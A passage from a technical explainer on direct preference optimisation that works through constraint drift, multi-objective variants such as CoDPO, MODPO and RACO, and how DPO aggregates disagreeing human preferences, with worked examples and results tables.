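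Counting conflict pairs can also miss a conflict entirely. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) examines the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of Anthropic's public dialogue data, which share under 1% of their prompts, and finds no pair with opposite labels in the two parts. The conflict does not appear in any single pair because the two values pull the model in different directions on different prompts.

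### Pressure and repair

A penalty measures how badly a response does on the second criterion. It could be the response's length, or 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. On a conflict pair, the chosen response has the higher penalty, so a DPO step towards it tends to raise the policy's average penalty. Liu and Yan call this pressure. On the other pairs, which they call matching pairs, the step tends to lower the average, and they call this repair. Constraint drift is the rise in the average penalty during training when pressure outweighs repair.

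The effect of a pair depends on DPO's weight factor, on the cost gap between the two responses, and on how far learning the pair changes the policy's average cost per unit of that gap. The weight factor starts out equal for all pairs, and Liu and Yan assume that the last quantity is about the same for conflict pairs and matching pairs. Both then cancel from the ratio of repair to pressure, leaving a diagnostic that needs no training run:

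$$\rho = \frac{(1-p_c)\times \text{average cost reduction on matching pairs}}{p_c\times \text{average cost increase on conflict pairs}}$$

Here p_c is the share of conflict pairs. Suppose it is 60%, and the chosen response's cost is 2 higher than the rejected one's on the average conflict pair and 1.5 lower on the average matching pair. Repair is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 and pressure is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so ρ is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. Intervention is needed when ρ is below 1. If the chosen response's cost were 4 lower on the average matching pair, repair would be 1.6 and ρ would be 1.33, so plain DPO would be enough even though most pairs still conflict.

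The yes-or-no part of this test depends only on average cost, because the ratio falls below 1 exactly when chosen responses have a higher average cost than rejected ones.

To check the diagnostic, Liu and Yan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct five times on each of six datasets. They gave conflict pairs average weights between 0, which drops them, and 1, which is plain DPO, and looked for the weight at which drift changed sign.

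| Dataset | Basis for the chosen response | Second criterion | Conflict pairs | Diagnostic | Observed break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness rating | Brevity | 57% | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| GSM8K | Detail of explanation | Correctness | 71% | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| ARC | Reward-model score | Correctness | 58% | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Math-Calc | Amount of calculation | Correctness | 56% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
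| Reddit summaries | Human preference | Brevity | 58% | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Safety | 2.5% | 1 or more | none |

Under plain DPO, the cost rose on the first five datasets and stayed almost flat on the last, so the diagnostic was correct on all six. But the only dataset that needed no intervention was an easy case, since just one pair in forty contained a conflict. A dataset with a ratio just above 1 would be a harder test. On four of the five datasets that did need intervention, the diagnostic is higher than the break-even weight, so a developer who relied on it would leave some drift uncorrected.

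The cancellation also holds only at the start of training. When Liu and Yan recomputed the ratio on HelpSteer2 with the actual weight factors during training, it fell from 0.71 to 0.60.

Most of the drift was small. Plain DPO added 20 characters to an average length of 1,227 on HelpSteer2 and one character to an average of 126.5 on the Reddit summaries. On GSM8K, the probability of a wrong answer rose from 36% to 42%. These figures describe how the policy divides its probability between the two stored responses in each pair, so they are weak evidence about the length or correctness of new text.

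### Correcting the drift

Liu and Yan's remedy is Conflict-aware DPO (CoDPO). Before training, it lowers the weights of conflict pairs until their average equals the diagnostic, with the most severe conflicts losing the most. In the worked example, the average weight would be 0.5. During training it also shifts each pair's margin by an amount proportional to the cost gap Δc:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{CoDPO}} = -u\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta - m_{\mathrm{ref}} + \lambda\,\Delta c)\big)$$

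Each pair has a weight u, which is 1 for matching pairs. On a conflict pair, Δc is positive, so the pair produces a smaller update, as if the model had partly learned it. A matching pair produces a larger update. λ starts small. The average cost is checked every 500 steps, and if it has risen, λ increases, up to a limit.

The margin shift has the same effect as running DPO with a reference model that gives high-cost responses less probability. The best policy for that reference model maximises the preference reward minus βλ times the cost, which is again a weighted sum, with a weight that comes from a formula.

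CoDPO reduced drift by 68% on HelpSteer2 and 36% on GSM8K, but by only 16% on ARC and 7% on Math-Calc. It didn't weaken preference learning. On HelpSteer2, its policy gave the chosen response 64% of the pair's probability on average, against 57% for plain DPO. An automatic judge rated the two models' new responses as tied in 75.5% of comparisons. The absolute figures call for some caution, because plain DPO's drift on HelpSteer2 is 59 characters in this comparison and 20 in the earlier experiment, with the same preference score in both.

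### Putting the weights into the loss

Multi-Objective DPO (MODPO) lets the developer set the weights directly. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, start from separate feedback on each value. Let w be the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on safety. For any two responses to a prompt, the policy that is optimal for the weighted sum satisfies

$$\beta\,(m_\theta - m_{\mathrm{ref}}) = w \times \text{helpfulness gap} + (1-w)\times \text{safety gap}$$

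Solving for the helpfulness gap and putting the result into the Bradley-Terry model for the helpfulness labels gives the loss:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{MODPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta\,(m_\theta - m_{\mathrm{ref}}) - (1-w)\,g}{w}\right)$$

Here g is the chosen response's safety score minus the rejected one's. A reward model trained beforehand on the safety data computes both scores. When w = 1, the loss is ordinary DPO on helpfulness.

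In the opening example, A beats B by 3 on helpfulness and loses by 5 on safety. With a helpfulness weight w of 0.7, the target for the scaled margin is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 5 = 0.6, or a gain of 6 nats for A if β is 0.1. With equal weights, the target is −1, so the policy should move 10 nats towards B, even though the helpfulness label favours A. As in plain DPO, reaching these targets takes many labels per pair.

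Training on both sets of labels at once with a weighted sum of the two DPO losses takes less compute than MODPO but gives a different result. If the helpfulness label favours A and the safety label favours B, the weighted loss is lowest when σ of the scaled margin equals w, the weight on helpfulness. The scaled margin is then 0.85 when w is 0.7 and 0 when the weights are equal, no matter how much A and B differ in helpfulness or safety. MODPO keeps the size of these differences because its reward model supplies g.

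Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on BeaverTails, a dataset of answers to risky prompts with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and on long answers to factual questions. They compared Pareto fronts, where a model is on the front if no other model does better on one value without doing worse on another. In a controlled test where two reward models stood in for people, MODPO's front was at least as good as the one from RLHF with weighted rewards, and better than the one from weighted DPO losses. Training one model with MODPO took 4.0 GPU-hours for safety, compared with 13.8 for RLHF, and 9.4 for the factual questions, compared with 34.0.

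Zhou and colleagues relied on automatic evaluators and mostly tested two values at a time. They also acknowledge that real preferences may not be weighted sums. MODPO is also less convenient than DPO, since it needs a reward model and a separate training run for each setting of the weights.

### Which values actually compete?

An adjustable weight is only useful if the two values compete. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, asked whether developers can predict this before training. They paired helpfulness with seven other qualities, using human scores from HelpSteer (the predecessor of HelpSteer2) and GPT-4's scores from UltraFeedback. They tested two predictors. The first was the conflict rate, the share of response pairs where the two values favour different responses. The second was the correlation between the two values' scores when the reward model ArmoRM rated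 the reference model's answers to a set of prompts. Then they trained MODPO at several weights and checked whether both values improved.

| Value paired with helpfulness | Scores from | Conflict rate | Correlation | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | People | 2.7% | 0.98 | All five |
| Coherence | People | 6.7% | 0.91 | All five |
| Complexity | People | 20.2% | 0.10 | Two of five |
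| Verbosity, more is better | People | 22.6% | −0.16 | One |
| Verbosity, less is better | People | 77.4% | 0.16 | None |
| Honesty | GPT-4 | 18.1% | 0.85 | None |
| Instruction following | GPT-4 | 16.4% | 0.88 | None |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 19.2% | 0.81 | None |

The predictors worked well on HelpSteer. Correctness and coherence each rose together with helpfulness at every weight, so one model can achieve both values in either pair. Helpfulness and concision traded off, as expected from their high conflict rate. The two verbosity rows use the same scores in opposite directions, so their conflict rates add up to 100%. The conflict rate therefore depends on the pair of goals as well as the dataset.

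The predictors failed on UltraFeedback, where high correlations and moderate conflict rates suggested that the values would improve together, but every model scored worse than the reference model on the second value. Long, repetitive responses are a likely explanation. Some of these models averaged more than 900 words per response, and over 95% of their responses repeated a four-word sequence. When Tsoi and Dönmez regenerated the responses from the same models with settings that discourage repetition, average length fell by 59% and scores on both values rose by 0.10 to 0.15. On HelpSteer, length fell almost as much but the scores barely moved.

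With repetition under control, the MODPO models score above the reference model on helpfulness, honesty and instruction following at every weight. On truthfulness, they score between 0.543 and 0.574, below the reference model's 0.595. Repetition therefore accounts for most of the apparent conflict on UltraFeedback, but not all of it. This conclusion is provisional because the new settings changed the wording and content as well as the length, ArmoRM scored both versions, and Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model only once.

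### Correcting the gradients

Weighting the losses can also make one of the values worse, because each training step moves against the weighted average of the gradients. In a model with only two parameters, for example, the gradient of the helpfulness loss might be (1, 0) and that of the safety loss (−0.5, 1). With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the average is (0.7, 0.2). A small step against it lowers the helpfulness loss at a rate of 0.70 but raises the safety loss at a rate of 0.15, although other directions would lower both.

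*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called RACO. It computes a separate DPO loss for each value, so it needs no reward model, and then corrects the average gradient. Within a set distance of that average, it chooses the gradient that makes the smallest improvement on any value as large as possible. If the distance is 0.4 times the length of the average gradient, the corrected gradient in the toy case is (0.57, 0.46). The helpfulness loss now falls at a rate of 0.57 and the safety loss at 0.18.

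RACO takes its correction from an older method, CAGrad. On language models, CAGrad tended to overcorrect in favour of the value with the smaller weight, so RACO caps each value's share of the correction at the weight the user gave it. The cap makes no difference in the toy case, where only safety enters the correction.

RACO provably converges to a point where no small step improves every value. By the same theorem, that point is also a stationary point of the ordinary weighted loss. RACO therefore changes the optimization path more than the endpoint, so any advantage has to come from stopping before convergence or from reaching a better stationary point. It also can't help within a single pair whose two labels are opposite, because the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so any improvement has to come from the other pairs.

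In the team's first experiment, which used 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries, quality and brevity conflicted in 60% of the pairs because the summary that people judged better was also the longer one. RACO still reached a better Pareto front than weighted DPO losses or AMoPO, a competing method without a reward model. On Llama 3.1 8B, with a weight of 0.8 on quality, only RACO improved brevity as well as quality.

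The safety results were less consistent. GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, compared RACO's responses with those of the two competitors on four models. At equal weights, RACO's win rates ranged from 47% to 71%, and three of the eight were below 50%. The team also tuned the size of the correction for different models, choosing values from 0.4 to 0.8.

### Should developers drop conflict pairs?

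One possible remedy for drift is to drop the conflict pairs. In Liu and Yan's experiments, this lowered the average cost on every dataset. On GSM8K the probability of a wrong answer fell from 36% to 23%, whereas plain DPO raised it to 42%. But dropping the pairs also weakened preference learning. On four datasets the policy kept only 7% to 41% of plain DPO's gain in the probability of chosen responses, and on Reddit summaries that probability fell below the starting model's.

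How bad this is depends on the dataset. Some loss was inevitable because the measure covers all the training pairs, including the ones left out of training. On GSM8K, the 7% figure is hardly a loss, because the policy failed to learn a preference for detailed wrong answers over plainer right ones. But in HelpSteer2, the dropped pairs contain long answers that people found more helpful, and a developer would normally want to learn from them.

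*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for keeping conflict pairs. Its method, OGC-DPO, selects which labels to collect. Each query compares two responses on one value, such as safety. The method estimates each label and prioritizes queries where that estimate differs most from the policy's current preference, provided that earlier labels don't already cover similar queries.

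This rule favors conflict pairs because the policy implies a single probability for each pair, which can't match two different estimates. Suppose response A has an estimated 80% chance of winning on helpfulness and a 20% chance on safety. The policy's probability for A must then be at least 30 percentage points away from one of those estimates. When the values agree, the policy can match both estimates, after which it has nothing more to learn from the pair.

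Vu and colleagues trained three models on three datasets, using 1,800 labels per run. Conflict pairs made up 50% to 60% of the pairs the method selected on PKU-SafeRLHF, 29% to 44% on UltraFeedback and 58% to 80% on HelpSteer. When the team excluded conflict pairs and used the same number of labels on other pairs, the average reward fell in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The drop was largest on PKU-SafeRLHF and small on the other two.

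The experiment is better evidence than the argument about the 30-point gap, because a gap that can never close may also produce updates that cancel out without teaching the policy anything. The experiment is still limited, because reward models both supplied the labels and scored the results. Also, on HelpSteer, which has five values, excluding pairs with conflicting values removes so many that the smaller selection may explain some of the performance loss.

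These results are compatible with Liu and Yan's. In OGC-DPO, every label belongs to a named value and enters that value's own loss, and RACO's method combines the gradients. The policy can then learn from a conflict pair that A is more helpful and B is safer, whereas under plain DPO it would learn only that A is better. Jang and colleagues found something similar when they told an image generator which image had won on each dimension. Training on conflict pairs alone then gave better results than ordinary DPO on a random sample. Reducing the weight of severe conflicts is a reasonable compromise if a dataset has only one overall label per pair, but there is little reason to discard them if it has a label for each value.

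### Who chooses the weights?

All of these methods still depend on someone, or some rule, to settle the trade-off.

| Method | Who or what sets the trade-off | When |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | Each labeller, without recording it | During labelling |
| CoDPO | A formula, after the developer picks the second criterion | Before and during training |
| MODPO | The developer, with one model per setting | Before training |
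| RACO | The developer or user | Before training |
| OGC-DPO | The developers, who used equal weights; the selection rule decides which values get labels | During training |

With MODPO, a user who wants a setting that no model was trained for has to approximate it. Tsoi and Dönmez tried two approximations, using the model with the nearest weight and merging the parameters of the two nearest models. Merging came closer to a properly trained model on harmlessness and did about as well on helpfulness, but neither method was reliable. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, use a model with a separate output layer for each value on top of a shared network, which lets the user set the blend when the model generates text.

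Sun and colleagues draw the weights on values such as helpfulness and honesty at random during training, so that one model learns many trade-offs. Their benchmarks give little evidence of whether it did, since average accuracy was 45.63% with all the weight on helpfulness and 45.61% with all of it on honesty. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) uses an adversary that steers training towards the weights on which the policy does worst. On Reddit summaries, where the values hardly conflicted, the model gave nearly the same responses at every setting.

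Some values shouldn't be weighted at all. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, about 2.1 extra points of helpfulness make up for a five-point loss of safety, however unsafe the response already is. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) distinguishes such trade-offs from vetoes, where safety or the law should override helpfulness. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* replaces weights with thresholds, so the policy maximises one main value while keeping the others above a minimum. A safety minimum of 5 for every response would rule out A in the opening example, however helpful it was, but a minimum for the policy's average safety would not, because enough safe responses could offset A's low score.

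## What does DPO learn when people disagree?

Suppose 75% of people prefer response A to response B, and the reference model gives both responses the same probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is ln 3, or about 1.1. Dividing this by a β of 0.1 gives a log-probability gap of about 11 nats. The optimal policy is therefore 3^10, or 59,049, times as likely to give A as B, even though 25% of people prefer B.

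More labels wouldn't change this, because DPO has already fitted the split exactly. Its implicit rewards predict that 75% of people will choose A. The policy exaggerates the split because it raises the odds to the power 1/β:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here p is the share of people who prefer A. With β at 0.5, the odds of A are 9 to 1, and with β at 1 they are 3 to 1, the same as in the population. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that RLHF with a perfect reward model and a perfect optimiser has the same optimum as DPO, so the objective the two methods share is what amplifies the majority's preference. They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. At 0.01, even a 51 to 49 split gives the majority's response a probability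 of 98%.

Whether amplification is a fault depends on why people disagree. If A is the correct answer and a quarter of the labellers chose the other answer by mistake, everyone wants a model that almost always gives A, as Slocum and colleagues accept. Labellers disagree on 37% of the pairs in Anthropic's public dialogue data, and researchers attribute much of that to random error. But if the prompt asks for an opinion on taxes, the split may reflect heterogeneous preferences, meaning stable differences between groups of people, and the policy will then almost never give the smaller group's answer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes matching the population's split only on prompts that have no single correct answer.

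Soft Preference Learning, the remedy from Slocum and colleagues, splits β's two roles between two parameters. The loss becomes −log σ(α m_θ − β m_ref), where α controls how sharply the policy favours popular responses and β controls how strongly the reference model influences it. With α at 1 and a reference model that gives both responses equal probability, a 75 to 25 split in preferences stays at 3 to 1. In their experiments, though, quality fell as α approached 1, and values between β and 1 worked best. They suspect noise in the labels. Another possible reason is that the optimal policy raises the reference model's probabilities to the power β/α, which can leave the reference model with too little influence to keep text fluent. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, a response that the reference model considers a million times less likely than another ends up only about four times less likely, before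 accounting for reward.

### Borda count instead of average reward

With only two responses, one reward gap can reproduce any split in labellers' preferences. With three or more, and groups that want different things, usually no set of scalar rewards reproduces every split, so training produces a compromise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied this compromise for reward models in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They proved that when there is hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input, such as who the labeller was, the learned rewards rank responses by Borda count. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating an alternative drawn from the dataset.

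Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, carried the result over to DPO. The reason takes one line. Let 𝒟(y′) be the frequency with which response y′ appears in the dataset as an alternative. At the minimum of the loss, its derivative with respect to each implicit reward is zero, which requires

$$\sum_{y'} \mathcal{D}(y')\,P(y\succ y') \;=\; \sum_{y'} \mathcal{D}(y')\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')\big)$$

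The left-hand side is the Borda count of y. The right-hand side increases with the implicit reward of y, so a response with a higher Borda count also has a higher implicit reward. The argument assumes unlimited data, a policy that can represent any distribution, and pairs whose two responses come independently from 𝒟.

A Borda count doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions and learns from its users' feedback. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of reward when the chatbot mentions the grant and the other 20% gain 10, mentioning it raises the average reward by 1.2. But it wins only 20% of comparisons, so DPO trains the chatbot to leave it out.

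Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from comparisons of this kind, even with unlimited data. The two rankings agree if people's deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every response, which is roughly what random error looks like. It also isn't obvious that intensity should always count. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

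The dependence on 𝒟 is harder to defend. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two equal-sized groups judge three responses, and A and B appear equally often in the dataset.

| Response | Reward, group 1 | Reward, group 2 | Average reward | Borda count if C is 2% of the samples | Borda count if C is 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 50.05% | 50.20% |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5 | 50.14% | 50.18% |
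| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 45.33% | 45.43% |

B has the highest average reward and narrowly beats A in direct comparisons, winning 50.2% of them. But A beats C 57.5% of the time, while B beats C only 52.0% of the time. Adding a few more samples of C can therefore make A the winner, even though nobody's opinion has changed and C loses to both. If the three responses appear equally often, A has an average win rate of 52.4% and B has 50.7%. If every labeller's choices then become noisier, B leads again.

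The second example from Shirali and colleagues concerns the length of summaries. A third of people strongly prefer long summaries (reward 4, against 1 for medium and 0 for short), a third prefer short ones by the same amounts, and a third slightly prefer medium ones (reward 1, against 0 for the others). The average reward is 1.33 for both short and long summaries and 1 for medium ones. Yet the medium summary has the highest Borda count, because it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives all three lengths equal probability, the best policy for average reward makes short and long summaries each 28 times as likely as medium ones, while DPO makes medium summaries 14% more likely than either.

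One could defend the medium summary, since two of the three groups prefer it to a short one and two prefer it to a long one. Shirali and colleagues defend the average on technical grounds. Preference labels determine each group's rewards only up to an added constant, and a weighted sum of the groups' rewards is the only kind of aggregate whose ranking doesn't depend on those constants. They weight each person equally and accept that this is a social and political choice.

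The team then looked for such reversals in real data from Pew Research Center surveys. One question asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to seriously consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The team used the shares of Republicans, Democrats and everyone else who chose each option to estimate its reward for each group. The third option had the highest Borda count, although it was each group's second or third choice. "Not at all likely", the Republicans' first choice, had the highest average reward. The Borda winner changed when the team altered how often each option appeared as an alternative, by a total of 20 percentage points.

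Across 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, changing these frequencies could reorder the options in 306 (20%) and replace the top option in 136. For half of the 306, a shift of less than 23 points was enough. Real datasets could easily differ by that much, since the frequencies depend on which model wrote the responses. But the survey respondents were describing their own plans rather than comparing a chatbot's answers, and the team used a model of choice to infer the pairwise win rates.

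Under DPO, adding a voter who ranks a response first can lower that response's probability, as Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) show in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*. This can't happen under the standard probabilistic version of Borda's rule, although DPO is now commonly described as a Borda vote. For one prompt in CoVal, an OpenAI dataset of people's rankings of four responses, they used Mistral Nemo as the reference model and set β to 0.1. Adding one voter who ranked a response first cut its probability from 87% to 27%. This can happen because a win that the Bradley-Terry fit already predicted changes little, while an unexpected result further down the same voter's ranking can raise a rival response by more.

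Such reversals are uncommon but not extremely rare. With β at 0.1, they occurred for about 14% to 20% of the prompts on which a single voter could shift a probability by at least one percentage point, and those prompts were a minority of the 1,399 in CoVal. The reversals nearly disappeared when the reference model gave all four responses equal probability, so most of them come from very lopsided reference models. Holliday and colleagues also trained real models with DPO on these rankings and reproduced almost all of the predicted reversals.

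### Preferences that form a cycle

Some patterns of disagreement produce tied Borda counts, so DPO learns no ranking. Suppose Ann ranks three responses A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cleo ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle, which no scalar reward can represent. All three Borda counts are 50%, and DPO's best fit gives the responses equal implicit rewards. It therefore predicts an even split on every pair, although the true split is two to one, and the policy keeps the reference model's probabilities.

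If three voters rank three responses at random, the chance that their majority preferences form a cycle is 1 in 18. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model can represent a group's majority preferences exactly when they contain no cycle. They also prove that, with three or more labellers, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Their model of the population gives every possible ranking some chance of occurring. A language model can write so many responses that some almost certainly form a cycle, but these may all be unimportant ones. The theorem doesn't show how often real labellers' favourite answers form a cycle.

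Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model. It takes a prompt and two responses together and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other, so it can represent cycles. Training then becomes a game between two policies, in which each tries to write the response that people prefer:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

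The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For Ann, Ben and Cleo, it gives each response a probability of one third, so any single response wins exactly half of its comparisons with the policy. The practical algorithm, Nash-MD, samples one response from the current policy and the other from a blend of the current and initial policies. The reward is the preference model's output for the pair, with a KL penalty as in RLHF.

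Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium also reflects diversity better. In one of their examples, three groups making up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population have preferences that form a cycle. The equilibrium gives the three responses probabilities of 32%, 34% and 34%, while a policy that only maximises reward always gives the same response. That comparison leaves out the KL penalty. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives the three responses equal probability, the optimal policy for RLHF and DPO gives them probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%, so it still produces all three often.

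Nash learning also does little for the minority in the 75 to 25 split. A always beats B in a majority vote, so without a penalty the equilibrium is to give A every time. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, in general, the equilibrium mixes responses only if no single response beats all the others by majority. A KL penalty leaves B some probability, and with a penalty weight of 0.1 the equilibrium favours A by about 12 to 1. The odds stay this moderate because the game's payoff is a win rate between 0 and 1, with no steep logarithm. But Munos and colleagues reported their results at a weight of 0.008, where the odds are more than 10 trillion to 1.

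Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) give a stronger argument for Nash learning in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They study how far a method's average utility can fall below the best achievable when each user follows their own Bradley-Terry model. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and s measures how sharply people's choices follow them. If each user supplies one comparison, every method falls short by a factor of roughly s/2 on some population. When s is 5, people pick a perfect response over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, and the factor is about 2.5. Nash learning never does much worse than this bound. For RLHF and DPO, the worst-case factor can grow exponentially with s when the policy must stay near a reference model, and it is unbounded if the dataset pairs responses in a correlated way. DPO may do far better on a typical population.

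Nash learning can make a response less likely when a voter ranks it higher, which DPO never does. Holliday and colleagues found a CoVal prompt on which a response's probability fell from 59% to 45% after one voter moved it up in their ranking. Nash learning also depends on the order of the data. For one prompt, training on half of the voters and then the other half made one response nearly certain, and reversing the order made a different response nearly certain. An idealised DPO update gives the same policy in either order, which is convenient for developers who train in stages.

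### Would more binary labels help?

Developers have an obvious response to all this, which is to collect more preference pairs from more people. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that it can fail completely. Take a population in which half the people have exactly the opposite preferences to the other half, and let each person label one pair. If the reward gap on a pair is d for one half and −d for the other, the share of people who choose the first response is

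$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(d) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-d) = \tfrac12$$

This holds for every pair and every value of d, so even an infinite dataset would look the same whether the two camps were strongly opposed, mildly opposed or indifferent.

Asking people to choose the best of three responses breaks the tie. Suppose one group gives A, B and C rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the other gives them −2, 0 and 2.

| Population | Split on any two responses | Choices among A, B and C |
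|---|---|---|
| Everyone indifferent | 50 to 50 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Opposed camps, rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 50 to 50 | 38%, 24%, 38% |
| Opposed camps, rewards of 2, 0 and −2 | 50 to 50 | 44%, 12%, 44% |

B is everyone's second choice, so people pick it less often in a three-way choice as their preferences get stronger. Chidambaram and colleagues generalize this using a theorem from econometrics by Fox and co-workers, which shows that one three-way choice per person, from enough people, determines the whole distribution of preferences. The theorem assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, that the features vary enough across the dataset, that the responses people see don't depend on their preferences, and that the distribution's tails aren't too heavy. Real rewards over text are unlikely to be sums of known features, and Chidambaram and colleagues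 leave more general rewards as an open question.

In this example, a developer who wants one policy with the highest average reward loses nothing by using pairs, because every response averages 0 in all three rows. The missing information matters if the developer wants to serve the two camps differently, or even to know that they exist.

Collecting many binary labels from each person would also work, because we could infer each person's weights from their choices. But each person would have to label about as many different pairs as the reward has parameters, which is infeasible for a realistic reward model.

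### Repeat labels and abstentions

Differing tastes are only one explanation for a split. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three different situations in which the same pair gets a 50 to 50 split.

| What lies behind the split | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees | Abstentions, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks at random each time | 50% | 50% | 0% |
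| Half always pick A and half always pick B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form requires a choice | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The right way to handle disagreement depends on its cause. A developer could average out random choices, personalise the model if people fall into two stable camps, or have it ask a clarifying question if people find the responses incomparable. Anonymous forced choices give the developer no basis for choosing among these options.

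Their theorem describes exactly how much such data leaves open. Count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. Let μ be the average label, τ the variance between people's own average labels, and a the share of judgements in which the person has no preference either way. An anonymous dataset of forced choices determines μ and is compatible with every combination that satisfies

$$a \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1 - a - \mu^2$$

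The 75 to 25 split, where μ is 0.5, could come from two stable camps with nobody indifferent, which puts τ at its maximum of 0.75. It could also come from a population in which half the people firmly prefer A and the rest have no preference, so nobody prefers B. In both cases, DPO at β = 0.1 would favour A by 59,049 to 1.

Asking the same person twice recovers τ, because the rate at which two people disagree, minus the rate at which one person contradicts their own earlier label, equals τ/2. In the 75 to 25 split, two people disagree 37.5% of the time. If people contradict themselves 10% of the time, τ is 0.55 and most of the disagreement is stable. An abstain button recovers the value of a directly, and a tie button like those some DPO variants use would serve the same purpose. Recovering everything requires both repeated labels and an abstain or tie button.

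The mathematics is simple and convincing, but the experiments confirm it only on synthetic data that Saravanan and colleagues generated from their own model. In those simulations, a rule that used only binary labels chose among the three reactions with close to chance accuracy. Repeats and abstentions together made it possible to identify the right reaction reliably. Real labellers may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make their preferences look more stable than they are. Some would also press an abstain button to save effort.

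Another approach is to make an assumption instead of collecting richer labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a distribution of rewards for each response, with a wide distribution where hidden context seems to matter. They used Anthropic's dialogue data and withheld whether each label was for helpfulness or harmlessness. On prompts designed to defeat safety training, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. Scoring responses by the bottom 1% of the distribution reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness labels fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Although the width of the distribution was useful here, the results of Chidambaram and colleagues and of Saravanan and colleagues imply that it depends partly on the model's assumptions, since the labels alone can't determine it.

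### Training on richer labels

Suppose a developer does record which labels came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues show how DPO could use them. DPO effectively treats the average of people's choice probabilities as if it were the choice probability of an average person. Because σ flattens out at both ends, disagreement pulls the observed split towards 50 to 50, and DPO mistakes this for a smaller reward gap. If the average gap is 1 and its variance across people is also 1, about 68.6% of people choose the better response, and DPO infers a gap of 0.78. The correction adds a term to the predicted probability:

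$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) \approx \sigma(h) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(h)\,V$$

Here h is the scaled margin between the two responses and V is the variance of the reward gap across people. V can be estimated from pairs of labels by the same annotator, even if they concern different prompts, but not from anonymous labels. A model trained on such pairs learns how often the same person makes both choices. In a small synthetic test with three groups, plain DPO favoured a compromise response, whereas the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward. The correction is approximate and becomes less accurate as the groups' preferences diverge.

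If every group labels every pair, DPO with a rescaled margin can find exactly the policy that is best for average reward by training only on pairs where all groups agree. This works because, on those pairs, the odds that the consensus favours one response depend only on the sum of the groups' reward gaps. However, the method discards every pair on which any group dissents, and ten groups that are each evenly divided agree on only about one pair in 500. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any loss that trains the policy directly and is sure to find this policy with enough data has to ignore the pairs with disagreement.

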